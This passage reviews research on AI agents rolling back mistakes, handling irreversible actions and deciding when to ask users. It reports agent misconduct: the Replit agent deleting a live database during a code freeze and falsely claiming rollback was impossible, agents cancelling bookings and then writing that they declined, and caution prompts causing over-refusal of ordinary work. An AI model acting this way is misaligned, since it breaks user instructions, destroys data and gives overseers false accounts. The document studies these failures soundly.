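Two of these versions did worse than continuing without any rollback (62.2%), so a partial rollback can be worse than none. Restoring the context but not the folder leaves the agent mistaken about what its files contain. Restoring everything without keeping the lesson loses what the agent learned from the failure.

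In another test, the researchers took 50 failed runs and had GPT-5.4 continue from identical copies of the final state, with and without the rewind tools. It completed 30% of the tasks with the tools and 8% without them, so most of the runs still failed even when rollback was available. This comparison is fairer than most measures of recovery because both versions start from the same errors.

MettleBench favours rollback because its designers chose tasks where ordinary tools often destroy information. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of four tasks out of 89. Restarting lowered the rate to 70.8%.

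### When to go back, where to and what to remember

AgentRewind relies on the agent to recognise when it should go back, but agents often overlook their mistakes. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (September 2026), Yu, Yao and colleagues present Rollback-Induced Reflection, which gives more of the decision to separate calls to the same model. The method divides the problem into three questions.

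The first is when to intervene. The agent can request a rollback, but this only starts a review, and the reviewer may refuse the rollback. Reviews also happen on a schedule. After each one, the reviewer gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review follows after about 4 + 4(1 − ρ) steps. For example, an urgency of 0.75 means the next review comes in about five steps.

The next step is to choose where to resume. One model call picks out the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the failure. Another picks the latest checkpoint in that part from which the agent would avoid the same obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible. The newest checkpoint is often the wrong one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document and later saves an edit that fails a required check. Restoring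 the newest version brings back the rejected edit. If the agent then repairs it, the finished document does not show that the wrong version was restored.

When an agent returns to an earlier checkpoint, the method's notes include facts about the environment, past achievements and the reasons for the last failure. They leave out claims about the agent's current state, because going back can make those claims false. For example, if an agent found eggs on countertop 2, picked one up and then returned to an earlier checkpoint, there are still eggs on countertop 2, but the agent is no longer holding one.

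Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (with a limit of 50 steps), ScienceWorld (100) and GAIA (24), allowing at most 20 rollbacks per task. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it beat the best competing method by 3.09 percentage points with Qwen3-14B, 6.57 with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.04 with Qwen3.8-27B. On ScienceWorld, the agents used only about one rollback per task. With DeepSeek-V3, reviews, checkpoint selection and note-writing took about ten model calls per task, in addition to about 42 steps.

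The ScienceWorld results suggest that notes and rollback work best together:

| Model | ReAct | Notes only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

The choice of checkpoint also mattered. Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.6% when it always returned to the start and 72.0% when the checkpoint was chosen in a single model call. Both scores were below the 75.6% it reached with notes and no rollback.

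Yu and colleagues prove that an agent that can return to any checkpoint will, if it chooses optimally, do at least as well as one that can return to only some of them. The same is true of any extra options an agent is given, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a real model will choose well.

Some of the successful examples didn't strictly need rollback. In an ALFWorld run, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a soap bottle on the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. After a rollback, it found a soap bottle on the countertop and finished the task. The rollback removed the mistake from the context but didn't bring the agent any closer to the goal. *L*, the number of actions still needed, was four both just before and just after the rollback: go to the countertop, take the soap bottle, go to the toilet and put the bottle down.

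### Wrong diagnoses

Two of the failed runs show how a wrong diagnosis can persist after a rollback. In one, DeepSeek-V3 had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and since it could hold only one object, every later attempt to take the cloth returned "Nothing happens". The reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the objects. The first rollbacks returned the agent to a point where it was already holding the towel, and the notes eventually described the cloth as impossible to pick up.

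The fourth rollback was the first to go back far enough to leave the agent's hand empty, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. It used up its 100 steps, and six of its nine rollbacks returned it to the same checkpoint.

In the other run, the agent had to make red paper in ScienceWorld. It read the recipe (mix paper and red paint) 13 times but never tried the command "mix" in 150 steps and 14 rollbacks. Instead, it wrote in its notes that it was failing because it used the wrong name for the paper, and it tried 39 commands to examine the paper or pick it up.

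### Training on returns to earlier states

A model can also learn when to go back and what to write down. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) calls this retrospective exploration and uses two signals to train Qwen3-4B to do it.

For actions, the training compares different continuations from the same restored state and favours those that earned more. For notes, the reward is

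*r* = *v*⁺ − *v*⁻,

where *v*⁻ is the progress made on the abandoned path and *v*⁺ the progress made after the return. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, progress depends on the length of the shortest remaining solution. If the abandoned path ended nine moves from a solution and the new one ends four moves away, the note earns a reward of 5. The new path may also have gone better by luck, so this is a noisy measure of a note's usefulness.

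The table compares this training with ordinary GRPO. Each run could use up to 60 model calls, including those for writing notes. In the last column, the agent could also return after a failure that would normally end the game, with up to three attempts in total.

| Environment | GRPO, no rewind | GRPO, rewind | Ye and colleagues, no rewind | Ye and colleagues, rewind | Ye and colleagues, three attempts |
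|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 54.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 70.3% | 68.9% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 91.3% | 90.8% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 48.9% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

The rewind tool slightly lowered the success rates of both the GRPO-trained model and the untrained model in all four environments. The GPT-5.4 models used AgentRewind's tools well without special training, so small models may need such training more.

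Good notes mattered most when the agent had several attempts. Replacing them with the raw record of the abandoned path lowered the three-attempt score on MineSweeper from 95.3% to 69.7%. Rewinding within one attempt helped more on longer tasks, adding 1.3 percentage points on short tasks and 7.8 on long ones. However, the reward for an agent's actions stops when it rewinds, so the training gives no direct feedback on whether that was a good time to rewind.

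### When later work depends on the mistake

Going back can create new errors if other work already depends on what the agent undoes. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. Its first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and its second picks a time and sends invitations. If the calendars turn out to have been out of date, the agent can rerun the first subtask alone, but the invitations may then be for a time that is no longer among the proposed times.

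DART is a recovery system for agents that follow an explicit flow chart of subtasks. It identifies the subtask that failed and considers only checkpoints from which that subtask could safely resume. It then checks whether any later subtask depends on the failed one, meaning that it reads data the failed subtask wrote. If a dependent subtask has already committed its results, DART does not undo the failed subtask. Otherwise, it returns to the latest checkpoint that passes every check, or reruns the whole task if none does.

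Yang and colleagues caused failures at chosen points, such as timeouts and tool errors. In 21 test cases, each repeated five times, recovery had to preserve work the agent had already committed. The table gives the success rates, with the median number of repeated actions in brackets:

| Task type | Rerun everything | Restart the failed subtask | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 100% (18) | 0% | 100% (1) |
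| Scheduling | 100% (29) | 0% | 100% (1) |
| Diagnosis | 100% (16.5) | 0% | 100% (2) |

In one scheduling case, the agent failed at the final display step, after it had submitted the schedule. It could not restart the subtask, because that would have meant returning to a point before the submission. DART instead resumed from a later checkpoint and repeated one action. The result was the same with models from the GLM, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, though in a navigation case DART succeeded only 80% of the time with GPT. Restarting the failed subtask worked as well as DART when there was no later work to lose.

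DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and an audit found no errors in these 47 recovery decisions. But Yang and colleagues had reviewed and fixed the audit's criteria themselves, so the result mainly shows that DART follows its rules. People must also review the possible stopping points for each type of task in advance, and the system responds only to failures that produce a visible signal.

Rerunning the scheduling assistant's whole task could send everyone a second invitation, so Yang and colleagues can't be right, in this case, to call a full rerun "always safe but wasteful". Zhang and Liu point out that repeating a tool call may duplicate its effect, so a recovery system sometimes has to stop and ask for a review.

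### Trial in place of foresight

Rollback lets an agent find a good first move without foreseeing where it leads. In the two-door example, a greedy agent with rollback can go left, find nothing, return to the start with a note that the left room is empty, go right and earn 10. Without the note, it could go left again.

This is a form of tree search in which the agent carries out each path instead of simulating it. The note serves the same purpose as value propagation, because the agent uses it to change an earlier choice based on a later outcome. The agent observes where each path leads and does not rely on a language model's prediction, which could be wrong, although it can still misread the outcome, as it did with the towel. A high success rate with rollback is therefore poor evidence that a model plans ahead.

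An agent that can undo its actions can learn things that no planner could have worked out. If it hits a mine in MineSweeper and then goes back, it knows where that mine is, whereas even a perfect player who cannot go back must sometimes guess. The 95.3% with three attempts and the 58.8% without rewinding therefore measure different abilities.

How much trial and error an agent needs depends on how soon it learns that something is wrong. If a task has ten two-way choices and only the final result shows whether all of them were right, there are 1,024 sequences to try. MettleBench makes the search much easier by describing the first unmet requirement after each submission.

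Trying actions out also requires an environment that the system can restore. AgentRewind restores most files in the working folder, but it does not undo network requests or changes to outside services. If the agent sends an email and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the recipient still has the email.

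## Actions that cannot be undone

Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be rolled back. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that preceded it (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *POLAR*). Every action in Blocksworld is reversible in this sense.

A reversible action cannot make a solvable task unsolvable. If undoing it takes *k* actions, the remaining distance *L* rises by at most *k*, because the agent can go back and continue from there. An irreversible action can also leave the task solvable, as with the broken egg.

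### Messages, payments and files

The classical definition suits a game whose program keeps a complete list of facts. Elsewhere, whether an action can be undone depends on what counts as part of the state. If an agent posts a message and then deletes it, the channel looks as it did before, but people who read the message still know what was in it.

The definition also classifies every action as either reversible or irreversible, with no degrees in between. If a shop refunds a $5,000 payment but keeps a $5 fee, the refund doesn't exactly restore the earlier state, so the payment counts as irreversible, as does a $5,000 payment to a fraudster who disappears.

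With files, the same command can be reversible on one computer and irreversible on another, depending on the backups. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- There is a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

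Restoring an earlier state exactly can still do harm. In tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) replaces the two answers with four. It covers the case where a user changes a request while the agent is working on it, so that some of the agent's past actions no longer fit the request.

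| Class | Meaning | Example in a travel booking |
|---|---|---|
| No change | the action leaves the world as it was | searching for flights |
| Reversible | another action restores the world exactly | creating a draft itinerary |
| Compensable | no exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee |
| Permanent | no compensation exists, or it is prohibitively expensive | making a payment that has settled |

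The paper defines "idempotent" actions in words as those that don't change the world, but its formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file satisfies the formula even though it changes the world, so only the definition in words works.

### The Irreversibility Cost Principle

Suppose the agent has taken *n* actions when the user revises the request. According to the Irreversibility Cost Principle, the cost of each past action that conflicts with the new request depends on its class:

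- No change: zero.
- Reversible: the cost of the inverse action, which is usually small.
- Compensable: the cost of the compensation, which is above zero and which no algorithm can avoid.
- Permanent: the agent can no longer satisfy the revised request in full.

The proof has one case for each class of action. An action that changed nothing doesn't need to be undone, and a reversible action can be undone with its exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, so the agent must compensate for its effect instead. A permanent action can't be reversed or compensated for, so its effect remains and continues to conflict with the request.

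This mostly restates the definitions, but it relies on two things they don't establish. First, the definition of a compensable action doesn't require the compensation to use any resources. Second, the permanent class includes actions whose compensation would take too many resources, so satisfying the request might be possible but not worthwhile. Stricter definitions would fix both problems.

Whether an irreversible action conflicts with a later request depends on what else the user requires. Suppose an agent has bought a non-refundable $400 ticket to Rome, and the user now wants to go to Paris. The agent can simply buy another ticket if the user only needs to be in Paris on Friday. But if the user also set a $500 limit for the whole trip, the agent has $100 left, which may not be enough.

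### A booking in 20 steps

Zhai and colleagues also give a formula for how many costly actions to expect. They define the reversibility ratio ρ as the share of the available tools that belong to the no-change or reversible class. In a run of *n* steps, they argue, the expected number of actions with an unavoidable cost is at least

(1 − ρ)*n*.

For a travel booking with 20 steps and ρ = 0.9, this gives 0.1 × 20 = 2.

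The formula does not hold in general, because ρ is a proportion of tools and *n* is a number of steps. Suppose an agent has ten tools, nine for searching and drafting and one for booking. In 20 steps, it makes two bookings if it uses every tool equally often, but if it searches 19 times and books once, it falls below the formula's minimum of two. The paper's own test scenarios are also counterexamples. Each begins with eight steps from the no-change and reversible classes, none of them costly, but with ρ = 0.5 the formula predicts at least four costly actions in those steps.

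The ratio also leaves out timing. Suppose the two bookings are a hotel with a $50 cancellation fee and a $400 flight with no refund. The user changes the destination once, and the change is equally likely to come after any of the 20 steps. The expected losses are:

| Order | Hotel | Flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel at step 19, flight at step 20 | 10% × $50 = $5 | 5% × $400 = $20 | $25 |
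| Hotel at step 1, flight at step 2 | 100% × $50 = $50 | 95% × $400 = $380 | $430 |

Both runs have the same tools and the same actions, and the order alone changes the expected loss by a factor of 17.

Zhai and colleagues tested their theory with DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, on simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks. In each run, the user's revision contradicted the first costly action just after the agent had taken it. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5:

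| Agent | ρ = 1.00 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the revision from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |
| Undid conflicting work and replanned | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Continued without undoing anything | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |

The gap between the first two rows is 0.19 when every tool is harmless and 0.77 at ρ = 0.75, then falls to 0.68 and 0.44. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that the gap narrows as ρ rises. The pattern may arise because the agent had taken only one harmful action before the revision, however many harmful tools it had.

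The method in the second row returns to the point just before the earliest costly action that conflicts with the revision, and undoes everything after it. It did about as well as restarting the whole task (3.07 against 3.17 on average) and discarded 0.78 completed actions per run instead of 11.41. The paper proves that this is the cheapest point to return to, but an agent doesn't always need to return to a single point. If the hotel no longer suits the user but a restaurant booked afterwards still does, the method cancels both, although cancelling only the hotel would be cheaper.

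### What a better model can change

Zhai and colleagues write that improving the planner, the prompt or the language model "cannot reduce" the costs of compensable and permanent actions. This is true of the lowest possible cost once the agent has acted. For example, an agent that has bought a non-refundable ticket cannot get a refund by reasoning better.

Before acting, a better model can notice that the ticket is non-refundable, ask whether the dates are final or choose a flexible fare. Afterwards, it may find a cheaper way to compensate for the mistake than a weaker model would. An agent can also plan the order of its actions so that irreversible steps come later. The paper gives this kind of restructuring as an example of what can help, although it argues that only changes to the tools can.

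A model also has to know whether an action can be undone. In one well-known incident, an agent got this wrong even after it had acted.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze (a halt to all changes) and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin's company gives its own account on its website, SaaStr.

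According to Fortune (2025), the agent later wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but incorrect explanation of its actions.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 18 July, Lemkin posted that "the rollback did work", in a message reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as explaining that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents.

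The agent therefore described a recoverable deletion as permanent. According to SaaStr, the false information nearly prevented the recovery, so it could have made the loss permanent in practice. The published accounts don't establish whether the agent considered recovery before it deleted anything. It may have already believed that the deletion would be permanent, or it may have produced that claim only when Lemkin asked.

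Replit's main remedy was to change the tools. Previews, testing and the live app had all used one database, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and Replit began to separate them within days. Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, describes how the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. The model wouldn't have deleted the data if it had respected the freeze, but the separation protects the data even when the model doesn't follow instructions.

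### Refusing after the act

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents recognise when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ only in one detail, which determines whether the agent should go ahead. In one task, for example, a file's own data gives its version as 2024 but an official registry gives 2025, so the agent should report the conflict instead of writing the briefing the user wants.

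An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes one task and refuses or asks a question in the other. Always acting scores zero, and so does always refusing. The researchers ran 17 models, all available by May 2026:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
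| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted first and then wrote that it was declining. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of its runs on tasks that involved changing something, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A user who reads such a refusal may assume that the original booking still exists.

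Missing information explains only some of the failures. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the run, the agent had seen it and continued anyway in 74% of the failures. Agents were hardly more careful when a mistake would change something. They wrote a refusal in 63% of those runs, compared with 62% of the runs where they were only asked for information.

These scores do not specifically measure how well agents recognise permanent actions. Half of the pairs involve only requests for information, and the benchmark puts every tool that changes the environment in one category, whether or not the agent could undo the change. Each model also attempted each task only once.

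### What an agent sees before it cancels

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, concentrated on actions that the agent could not undo. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name. The researchers varied how much the search revealed about the second one. The table gives the share of runs, over all 16 tasks, in which the agent acted without asking:

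| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, and no other exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count of two, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, tested in October 2026) always opened the second record and then never acted. The 36 earlier agents usually didn't open it, although most of them could report the count when asked. More reasoning helped at least one of them, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort. Opening it more often cut the model's rate of acting to below 5%.

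Even the newest models nearly always acted when the search gave no sign of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether one or two records match, any agent must act without asking first equally often in both cases, so this behavior isn't a failure of reasoning. To protect the second Sophia Silva, an agent must also question users whose name matches only one reservation.

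A better search tool can prevent agents from changing the wrong customer's account. Researchers added a customer with the same name and postcode as the shopper to tau-bench, a test with simulated shoppers. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A tool that asked for the shopper's street and returned an account only if the street matched kept task completion close to its normal level.

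Making an action reversible can also make agents less careful. When Zhao and colleagues told 13 of the earlier agents that they could undo the action and gave them a tool for doing so, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Acting would be reasonable if they also told the user about the doubt, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing the count told the user in at most half of those runs.

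### Finding a way back before acting

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, tries to plan the recovery before it lets an agent act. An expert first lists which tools can reverse the effects of which others. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the list for a recovery sequence and scores each step *u* between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets its full weight, a compensation loses part of it, and an action with no way back gets 0. The sequence scores as much as its weakest step:

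φ = the lowest φ(*u*) in the sequence.

POLAR blocks an action if φ, its score for how well the action can be undone, is below 0.80. Suppose undoing a seat change scores 0.95 and cancelling a hotel scores 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7 because of the fee. If undoing an action requires both steps, φ is the lower of the two scores, 0.7, so POLAR blocks the action.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service. It raised the average reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. With Qwen3-8B, the reward on airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462. With the stronger Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. A likely reason is that customers often request actions that cannot be undone, and a stronger agent was more likely to be right when it took them. The reward measures completed tasks, so these results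 don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

POLAR does not run the recovery sequence in advance, so the sequence may fail when someone needs it. A high score also does not mean that the action is permitted. If its list had included a working rollback, POLAR could have approved the Replit deletion even though Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

### Labelling tools

A simpler remedy is to label each tool by how fully people can undo its effects and require approval for the riskier tools. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on a five-level scale. They put 333, which only read data, on the lowest level and 115 on the highest. The highest level includes any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later.

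Such labels are hard to assign. One of the two researchers later reviewed a sample with AI assistance and approved 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the original labels and 67 were higher. Many tools come with simple hints, such as whether they are read-only or destructive, but converting these hints to the five-level scale gave a different label for 118 of 481 tools.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their labelling rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have done so 1,895 times, so the labels did not reduce interruptions. The labelling rules did better when an attacker had planted instructions in the data. They would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for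 the simpler rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web visits as a way to leak data.

### Delaying the step or asking first

In the flight example, an agent that delays the permanent step would check that a suitable seat exists, settle the contradictory instructions and only then cancel the old booking. Delaying the cancellation needs no expert's list or extra approval, and the agent can still commit to the harmless steps in advance. However, the last seat may sell out or the price may rise while the agent waits.

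Delaying an action helps only if the agent learns something in the meantime. If the missing fact is what the user wants, the agent has to ask them. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose blocking an action when a required detail is missing, the agent can't confirm the current situation, or the user hasn't authorised that step. The agent then asks for the missing detail, makes one further check, or hands the decision to a person.

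In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, this blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. In scenarios where the agent had authorisation, usability was 75% to 92%. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that standard benchmarks discourage such pauses, because an agent may be scored as successful if it guesses a missing detail but may run out of steps if it stops to ask.

### The cost of too much caution

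Telling an agent to be careful can make it worse at ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues added a prompt line limiting agents to what the user's words authorised. The line cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9% when the search gave a count of two records. But it also cut most agents' rate of acting by more than 20 percentage points when there was only one record and nothing was wrong.

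Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance of an error and on what the error would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *D* the damage if it is, and *q* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would always catch the error, asking is worthwhile when

*pD* > *q*.

In the 20-step booking, suppose *p* is 2% for every step and each question takes $1 worth of the user's time. Asking about the $400 flight saves $8 on average, and asking about the hotel, with its $50 fee, saves $1, the same as the cost of the question. Asking before both bookings costs $2 and saves $9, while asking before all 20 steps costs $20 and saves hardly any more, because the other 18 steps cost little to undo. A user who has just approved 18 harmless steps may also approve the next one without reading it.
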